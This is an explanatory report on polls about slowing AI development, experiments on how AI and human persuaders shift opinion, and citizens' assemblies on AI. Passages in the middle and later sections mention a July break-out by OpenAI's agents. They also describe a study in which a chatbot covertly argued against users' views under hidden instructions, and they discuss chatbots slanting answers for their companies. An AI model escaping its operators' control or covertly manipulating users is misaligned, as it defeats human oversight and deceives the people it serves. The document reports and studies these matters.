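CBS and Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do. When CBS asked about "the speed of A.I. research and development", 12% of respondents said stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace and 7% speed up. Quinnipiac offered similar options, but its first two were to stop or slow down developing "powerful AI systems" until "their safety can be evaluated". Of its respondents, 30% chose stopping, 47% slowing down, 14% the current pace and 5% moving faster. These questions differ from the other three because a person may think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to keep up with Chinese ones.

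Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with a party breakdown. The gap was 10 points in Fox's January poll and 22 to 27 points in the three polls taken after Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Some people may have adopted their party leaders' positions in the meantime. However, the questions differed, and AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

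### Sampling error and the 22-point gap

*Sampling error* is the difference between a sample and the population that comes from chance in who is sampled. Pollsters report it as a margin on either side of the estimate, which should cover the true figure in about 95 out of 100 samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give a particular answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,140 people and an even split, that is 2.1 points. AP-NORC reports 2.9 because it weights people from under-represented groups more heavily, which makes the estimate less precise.

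All five majorities exceed 50% by more than their margins of error. The Republican majorities are less certain because the margin for a subgroup is wider. If about 400 of the 1,005 voters Fox polled were Republicans, the margin for them alone would be about 5 points, so the 54% might not reflect a true majority.

CBS finished interviewing on 18 September and Quinnipiac began six days later, yet their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, which is five times the margin of error for the difference between the two polls. That margin is the square root of the sum of the polls' squared margins, √(2.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.3 points.

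The wording of the questions probably helps explain the different results. CBS asked whether people want AI companies to go slower in general, without giving a reason or an end date. Quinnipiac asked whether they want companies to hold back powerful systems until somebody has checked them. Someone who believes that safety tests take a month, and wants full speed after that, could reasonably choose "keep the current pace" for CBS and "stop" for Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's wording also gave people a reason to choose caution, but its options for keeping the pace or speeding up gave no reason, such as staying ahead of China.

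The two sets of answers fit this explanation fairly well. Support for slowing down was only 4 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, but support for stopping was 18 points higher, as one would expect if the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" made a stop sound temporary. These are net figures, though, so some people may have moved from the current pace to slowing down while others moved from slowing down to stopping.

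The polls differed in method as well as wording. YouGov surveys volunteers from its online panel, whom it selects and weights to resemble the population. Quinnipiac has traditionally telephoned people at random, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an answer that some respondents volunteered, which suggests that interviewers spoke to them. People sometimes give a more respectable answer to a stranger on the telephone than they would in an online survey. Earlier questions can also affect answers. The Quinnipiac release begins with a question about whether future AI might threaten human survival, which worried 73% of respondents. If interviewers asked about that first, some people would have had extinction in mind when they reached the question about pace.

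A pollster could isolate the effect of the phrase by giving each wording to a random half of the same sample. Without such a test, nobody can say how many of the 22 points the phrase accounts for. The polls all show that more people want AI companies to slow down or stop than want them to continue at the current pace or faster. They give little idea of how many want a complete stop, because the estimates of 12% and 30% are so far apart.

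### Opinion before September 2026

News could also have changed people's minds between the two polls, but a swing of 22 points in a week would be extraordinary, and other polls show no sign of one. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that an Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71%, the same as in October. The July break-out and the September dispute over a slowdown both happened between May and October. The October figure covers only registered voters, so the match may be partly luck, but these events do not seem to have changed many people's answers.

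Earlier polls also found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, compiled some of them, including one from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow. The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures do not show that support fell. They do make it less likely that the public was merely repeating what company leaders said in September, because both polls were taken while those leaders were still racing to develop AI.

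General attitudes to AI have changed more. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Quinnipiac found that the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives stayed near 53% between March and September. Over the same months, opposition to a data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI) in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%.

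### What people want done

Someone who thinks AI is moving "too fast" may want companies to test their models for longer, Congress to license them, or the president to negotiate a treaty with China. Supporters of one of these policies may dislike the others. CBS and Quinnipiac asked only what companies should do, so a voter who opposes all regulation could have chosen "slow down" hoping that companies would do so voluntarily. Some people who chose it might be content with the White House accord, which contained no limit on speed.

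People's reasons for worrying about AI also matter. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone in the first group might prefer strict controls on who can use a powerful model over a limit on how quickly companies train the next one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

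Compulsory safety standards are popular in polls that name a specific policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

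In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, tested support for several policies. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever they were an option, preferring them both to no regulation and to a ban. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. An advocacy group can choose alternatives that make its own policy look better, but Quinnipiac, which was not promoting a policy, also found strong support for standards. Support for bans and pauses is harder to judge because the results depend so much on the terms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe.

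Even the question about standards, which mentions slower development as a drawback, doesn't specify how much slower. People who would accept a delay of three months might not accept one of ten years. The question also doesn't specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

AP-NORC asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, gave approximate shares for those who answered "extremely" or "very" important:

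- keeping AI under human control: about 8 in 10
- protecting American workers: about 8 in 10
- minimising environmental harm and growing the economy: most adults in each case
- promoting technological innovation: about half
- competing with China: slightly fewer than half

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that the parties largely agreed about human control, workers and innovation, but diverged more on the environment and on competition with other countries. Trump's main argument against a slowdown rests on competition, which the public as a whole rates below the other aims. But respondents rated each aim separately, so the poll does not show what someone who called both human control and economic growth extremely important would want the government to do when it cannot have both.

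### Slowing down while China does not

Trump argues that a slowdown would let China win, so the most useful poll question would ask whether people would still want a slowdown if it had that result. A Fox poll in December 2025 came close by asking voters to choose between two aims. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks to the country, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. However, voters could choose careful development without accepting that China would take the lead, since they could have thought that careful American companies would stay ahead anyway.

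Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China, 81% thought safety should come before innovation, and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Since 77 and 69 add up to 146, at least 46% of respondents must have wanted both a slower pace and an American lead. They could consistently want both if they thought the lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety, or if they expected China to slow down too. But a president who believes the country can't have both can learn little from their answers about which they would rather give up.

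None of the five questions about pace mentioned China, so neither Trump nor his critics can cite the results as public support for racing China or for slowing down unilaterally. Amodei and Lifland both want an agreement with China, and a poll showing majority support for slowing down under such an agreement would help their case more than any figure in the table.

### Trust in companies and politicians

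The same polls show little confidence in the people who now make decisions about AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that majorities of every age group and education level were sceptical, though Republicans were divided. Fox's December poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

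Voters don't clearly prefer the Democrats on AI either. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. In a New York Times/Siena poll published in mid-September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more and 40% Democrats. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described this as a small Republican edge, but the gap was within the margin of error, so the parties could easily have been tied or the Democrats slightly ahead. The two polls differ more in how many people picked a party, which was 82% in the Times/Siena poll and 44% in the AP-NORC poll. Many who named a party in the Times/Siena poll might have said "neither" to AP-NORC.

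### How much voters care

Whether politicians act on these majorities depends partly on how salient AI is as an issue. Gallup has long measured salience with an open question, printed in July as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup 2026). Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and its *Most Important Problem* table has no line for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% or less from April to September 2026, even after the July break-out.

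This method probably understates concern about AI. Someone who fears losing her job to a machine may answer "jobs", and someone angry at Trump's refusal to regulate may answer "the government". People also tend to name whatever is most pressing, so they are less likely to name a danger that may be a year away.

People show more interest in AI when the pollster brings it up. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Even then, AI came well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). This method has the opposite fault of overstating concern, because people can easily call many issues important. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted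 more than three of these issues among the most important.

The answers to the open question and the list are consistent. About a third of Americans say AI matters to their vote when asked about it, but hardly anyone ranks it first. So a politician who defies the public on AI may lose few votes, even if many people are annoyed.

### The November 2026 midterms

The 3 November election, which decided control of Congress, was the first national election since company leaders had called for a slowdown. Candidates of both parties had campaigned against the expansion of AI, and Claims Journal called it a key issue. However, PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that in the Associated Press's poll of voters, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. At most about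 3 in 10 therefore named any other issue, including AI.

Data centres attracted more attention. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls showing that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race. Before the election, Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

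CBS concluded that opposition to data centres had helped Democrats, since most opponents voted for them. But Democrats were already warier of AI than Republicans, and many of these voters would have chosen a Democrat anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still mainly voted for Republican candidates, evidently because party loyalty mattered more to them.

A vote against data centres is also a poor measure of what voters think about the pace of AI. Blocking enough of them would slow the frontier companies by limiting their computing, but Claims Journal traced much of the backlash to rising electricity prices. Someone who votes to keep their electricity bill down may be happy for OpenAI to train its next model in another state. The midterms showed that voters will act on the local costs of AI, but they didn't directly test whether voters would punish a politician for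 refusing to slow it down.

### Polls outside the United States

British polls have produced similar results on similar questions. In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. About 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. These results call for the same caution as the American campaigners' polls, because the sponsor has an interest in them. Britain also has fewer frontier AI companies than the United States, so its voters would lose less from a ban.

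Surveys that ask the same question in many countries make comparison easier, but they have mostly asked how people feel about AI products. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across all the countries. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

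That contrast is too large to dismiss, but it makes Chinese opinion look better understood than it is. Ipsos interviewed people online, and it warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Translation can alter the strength of a word like "concerned", and people in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others.

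The Ipsos question also differs from the one that matters to Trump and Amodei. If a shopkeeper in Chengdu likes her translation app, we still don't know whether she wants Chinese companies to race American ones to superintelligence, or whether she would welcome an agreement under which both slowed down. Many of the Americans who want a slowdown use AI themselves, and the same could be true in China.

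AI seems to be a low priority for the public in other countries too. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025 to name their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) listed the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading answers. Americans most often named politics, which came first in only eight other countries. The interviews predate the warnings of 2026, so they don't show whether people in other countries have since become more worried about AI.

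## Experiments on how firm opinions about policy are

A poll finding that people who fear AI are more likely to support a pause doesn't establish that fear is the reason. Someone who distrusts big companies may both fear AI and want a pause because of that distrust, so calming her fear might not change her opinion. To find out what influences an opinion, a researcher has to change one possible cause and see whether the opinion changes.

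The standard method is to randomly assign each participant to read either a warning about AI or nothing. Because the assignment doesn't depend on age, party or distrust of companies, two large groups will be alike on average in all these respects. If their answers differ, the cause is either the warning or chance. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 4.4 percentage points, so a larger gap is good evidence that the warning affected people's answers.

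### Wording and support for a pause in 2023

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. The polling company YouGov then found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause and 19–23% opposed it, depending on the wording. Elsey and Moss (2023) asked a more neutral question for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. One YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders signing the letter, but Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" had signed it and added that others disagreed. With this wording, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

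The wording may have caused the difference, but these were separate polls, and respondents were not randomly assigned between them. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its sample may have differed from YouGov's panel. One of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and support was still 60%. Elsey and Moss warned that some answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions", much as Converse had suspected of answers about electric power.

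### Arguments that changed beliefs more than policy views

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its energy use, or nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 21 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less. It averaged 42 among people who read nothing, and was 5 points higher among those who read the unfavourable text and 4 points lower among those who read the favourable one, though the 4-point difference could be due to chance. Every group supported regulation on average.

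Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling changed more easily, rising by 15 points after people read the favourable text. That text argued directly for the subsidy by describing energy savings in buildings. Many people had probably also never considered such a subsidy.

In the same experiment, attributing a text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. Telling people that scientists *agree* may work better. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI.

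Vocabulary seems to matter less than content. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages of neutral articles about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others referred to mechanisms. The wording had little or no effect on readers' views about losing control of AI, safety testing or AI's effect on society. A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, and their views shifted substantially. This supports the suspicion that Quinnipiac's phrase about evaluating safety raised support for stopping, because it gave people a reason as well as a different tone.

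### Concrete and catastrophic warnings

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn people about lost jobs or about human extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best overall, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction did worst.

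This method ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. It also doesn't measure whether anyone became more supportive of regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, but their focus groups gave them reason to be cautious about the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the risk as a reason for political action.

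In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Critics had feared that such warnings would distract people from bias, misinformation and job losses. One experiment found weak evidence that people came to see present harms as less serious, but the next and larger one did not repeat the result. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

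A campaigner can also use both kinds of warning. In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on dials. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the July break-out by OpenAI's agents, and ending with future catastrophes. These were focus groups, so they cannot show that this order works better than another. The break-out gave campaigners a real event to describe, so warnings of catastrophe may have become more persuasive since Trippenbach and colleagues tested them.

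The best message may also depend on the policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 American participants, found that fear was a major driver of support for a pause, but that for regulation, convincing people it would work seemed to matter even more than frightening them. The evidence about fear itself is weaker than the evidence about frightening messages, because researchers can randomly assign the messages but not the fear.

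### Arguments about China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 GovAI report, tested messages about an arms race with China and concluded that warnings about its dangers need to explain the trade-offs between policies.

Recent polls have asked about the trade-off directly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This survey comes closer to testing Trump's argument than the polls on the pace of AI development do, although stricter rules need not slow development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people value American leadership in AI highly when they rate it by itself. A pollster could measure how much the argument about China matters by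 asking everyone about a slowdown and adding a sentence about China for a random half of respondents.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far this could change opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot service they had built. After four weeks of use, they randomly split the participants into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued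 openly.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion on three questions about basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point (95% interval: −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, in conversations that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |
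| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and a shift of 0.034 would move them to the 51st.

Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged them to discuss economics, but the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The covert arguments were also less persuasive when people did encounter them. Velez and colleagues estimated their effect on those people at 0.07 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

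The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had included a chance to raise the subject within the previous day, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, which is larger than in the whole covert group but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

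*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, which covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy proposals, which participants rated from 0 to 100. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and AI increased it by 21p.

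AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to the length and speed of human replies, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues had also tested a chatbot that praised social media, and about 60% of its effect remained after three weeks. The 21-point shift on basic income may also have faded.

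Neither team tested opinions on AI policy. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and expected smaller effects on issues that divide the parties. AI policy may fall in between, because it is low on most people's list of concerns but opinion about the pace of AI development seems to have held steady through the arguments of 2026.

### Whether movable opinions should guide policy

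A message that changes many of its recipients' views can still have little effect on national opinion if few people receive it. This weakens an argument that opponents of a slowdown could make, that politicians should not take voters' views seriously if one conversation can change the views of a fifth of them. Suppose a conversation against slowing AI had the same 21-point effect and one adult in ten had it. National support for a slowdown would fall by about 2 points. To bring the 64% in the AP-NORC poll down to 50%, two-thirds of adults would need to have the conversation shortly before the poll, with nobody arguing the other side.

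In a 2007 study, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman randomly assigned people to receive arguments for one or both sides of local disputes. Equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, and strong arguments beat weak ones even when people heard the weak ones more often. If opinion on AI policy works the same way, it is most easily swayed when one side has better arguments or most of the audience, and only the second is a reason to distrust it.

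The people who would decide instead of the public are open to persuasion too. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If being open to persuasion disqualified people from influencing policy, it would disqualify Congress as well. An opinion that no evidence could change would also be a poor guide to policy.

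A better objection is that opinions might swing back and forth faster than sensible policy could. The experiments suggest that this is a bigger problem for the details of policy than for its general direction. Brodeur and colleagues' texts barely affected support for regulation but had a large effect on support for one particular subsidy. A politician can therefore rely more on a steady majority for some regulation than on a single poll about the length of a pause.

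### Telling learning from manipulation

A voter who changes her mind about AI after reading an accurate account of the July break-out has learned something. If she changes it because a chatbot invented a second break-out, the chatbot has manipulated her. Both accounts could move her opinion by the same amount, so researchers can't distinguish learning from manipulation by the size of the shift. They can't use how long it lasts either, because people forget good arguments and may remember lies for years.

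People's own impressions are also a poor guide to whether a persuader is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

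Another clue is whether a method of persuasion works equally well for opposite conclusions. The open chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against whatever each person already thought, and it moved supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. If the question were purely factual, at least one group would have moved away from the truth, but basic income is partly a question of value, and people who had heard only one side may have become better informed by hearing the other. The result would be easier to interpret if participants had heard both sides, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

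An experiment could more directly separate opinions changed by learning from those changed by deception. Researchers could randomly give people accurate or inaccurate arguments about slowing AI, then test their knowledge of the facts. They would later tell a random half of each group which claims were false, who had chosen the arguments and what the other side says. If people had learned, their knowledge should improve and they should mostly keep their new opinion after the disclosure. If they dropped the opinion once they knew the facts, it had depended on deception.

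Telling people only that an AI wrote an argument probably won't protect them from bad arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on messages about four policies, including drug imports and geoengineering, and the messages were just as persuasive with the label. That may be reasonable, since a good argument is still good if an AI wrote it.

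### Companies that own the persuader

An AI company could instruct the chatbot its customers already talk to every day to favour the company's position on regulation, whereas a car company that opposes a speed limit has to buy advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

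In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed immediately. Subtler persuasion is harder to spot, but the experiment on basic income suggests that it is weak and bad for business. People whose chatbot had argued covertly found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

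That result is less reassuring for AI policy than for most subjects. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, but people who use AI may well ask it whether AI is dangerous or will take their jobs. The company then doesn't need to change the subject, and the conversation can be as long as the open one that moved opinion by 21 points. Nobody has measured how a slanted answer to such a question would affect support for a slowdown.

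It is also unclear which way a company would slant the answers. A company in the lead might gain from rules that held back its competitors, while one that was behind might want no limits. So a shift in opinion among chatbot users, in either direction, would be hard to interpret without knowing what the chatbots had told them.

Outside auditors could find out by regularly asking each chatbot the same questions about AI policy and comparing the answers across companies and over time. Velez and colleagues recommend audits of this kind because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors would also need to pose as users with different politics and long conversation histories, since a chatbot may tailor its answers to each user. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could also read the hidden instructions, but the answers would still need testing because a company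 can build a slant into a model through training.

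## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls ask people what they think only after giving them time, information and opposing arguments. Both choose their members by *sortition*, or selection by lot. The ancient Athenians filled most public offices this way, and courts still use it to find jurors. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, the groups range from about 40 to 800 people, who often spend 40 hours or more taking part and can be paid for their time.

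### How an assembly works

In November 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage of the assembly.

The organisers posted a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers in a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to meet targets for characteristics such as age, sex, education and political position. Graduates, for example, made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group. Other assemblies use fixed quotas, such as 20 women and 20 men, and draw at random within them.

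On the first day, the members agreed on rules for their discussions, including equal speaking time. They heard an introduction to AI from a professor and talked with two members of parliament from different parties. On the second day, they questioned more experts, then split into small moderated groups to work out which issues mattered most. They chose eight clusters of issues by vote and cut these to five on the third day. On the last day, each group drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, voted where necessary and edited the wording.

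The members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Their preamble said that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They wanted politicians to act faster, and none of their proposals would slow AI down. The organisers had left the agenda open enough for members to propose a slowdown, but they had little reason to do so, because they were asked to advise Swiss politicians and Switzerland has little power over American companies.

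### How a deliberative poll differs

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to measure considered opinion, the view a person holds after learning about a question and discussing it. Researchers first survey a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in moderated small groups and agree on questions for experts. Experts with different views then answer these questions in front of everyone. At the end, each participant answers the survey again in private.

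A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so researchers can subtract the effect of the news. Suppose support for an AI slowdown fell from 64% to 54% among people who deliberated and from 64% to 60% in the control group. Deliberation would then account for 6 of the 10 points.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on anything, so the results show how divided they still are. But participants can only choose among the answers on the survey. An assembly can propose a policy that the organisers had not thought of, although its report may hide disagreement behind wording that everyone could accept.

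*Deliberative Polling* (qfrerichs, 2019) suggested using the method to find out what the public would think about artificial general intelligence if people understood it. Later polls have mostly asked about more ordinary products.

### Stanford's polls on AI

Fishkin directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several deliberative polls with AI companies. The first, for Meta in 2022, concerned bullying in virtual reality. Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, counted more than 6,300 participants in 32 countries. Later polls dealt with AI itself:

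| Date | Partner | Subject | People who deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | AI chatbots | 1,545 in four countries |
| 2024 | Meta | How AI agents should treat their users | About 900 in five countries |
| October 2025 | None | Colorado's AI law | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado |
| November 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash | AI agents | 503 in the United States and India |

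*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that discussion in the 2023 poll narrowed the gap in opinion between people who had used chatbots and people who had not. That poll had a control group of 1,108 people. The 2024 poll had a control group of about 1,000, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, which treats the 2024 poll as five separate deliberations because researchers recruited each country's sample independently.

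Participants in the November 2025 poll were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks. After discussion, they were open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it (Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*). They also preferred that agents ask users about their cultural preferences rather than guess them from a person's location or language (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

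The Colorado poll had the closest connection to public policy. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the state's law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance in hiring, health care and housing. By March 2026 a policy group was recommending how to put the law into practice. Birkeland (2026), in *AI policy group makes recommendations*, quoted a state senator who wanted consumers to be able to correct errors. It is unclear whether the deliberation influenced the recommendations or the senator's position.

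None of these polls asked whether companies should develop AI more slowly. Someone who would let an agent book her flights if it checked with her first might still want OpenAI to delay its next model.

### Assemblies convened by governments

Taiwan has the best claim to have changed policy through an assembly on AI. In 2024 Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, wanted to stop fraudulent advertisements that used AI to impersonate well-known people. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random telephone numbers asking what to do, and chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of about ten. Tang later said that members had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go further. An AI model combined the proposals from the 44 groups, and 85% of members agreed with the package. Legislation followed with support from several parties. Tang says impersonation advertisements fell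 by 94% within a year.

These figures come from the minister who convened the assembly. The fall may also be better evidence for the law than for the way Taiwan arrived at it, since a legislature could have passed the same law without consulting anyone. Still, the members' proposals became law quickly, which is rare.

Other governments have asked the public about narrower uses of AI. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a citizens' jury on "AI and Freedom" gave the science minister nine recommendations in March 2025, including a secure system for people to donate data to research (Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research*). North Rhine-Westphalia held its first statewide assembly in 2026, on AI and care for older people. Members proposed a chatbot to answer questions about long-term care (Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*).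 In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

These subjects fall within the powers of the governments that chose them. A county can decide whether its clerks use a chatbot, but not when Anthropic starts training a model.

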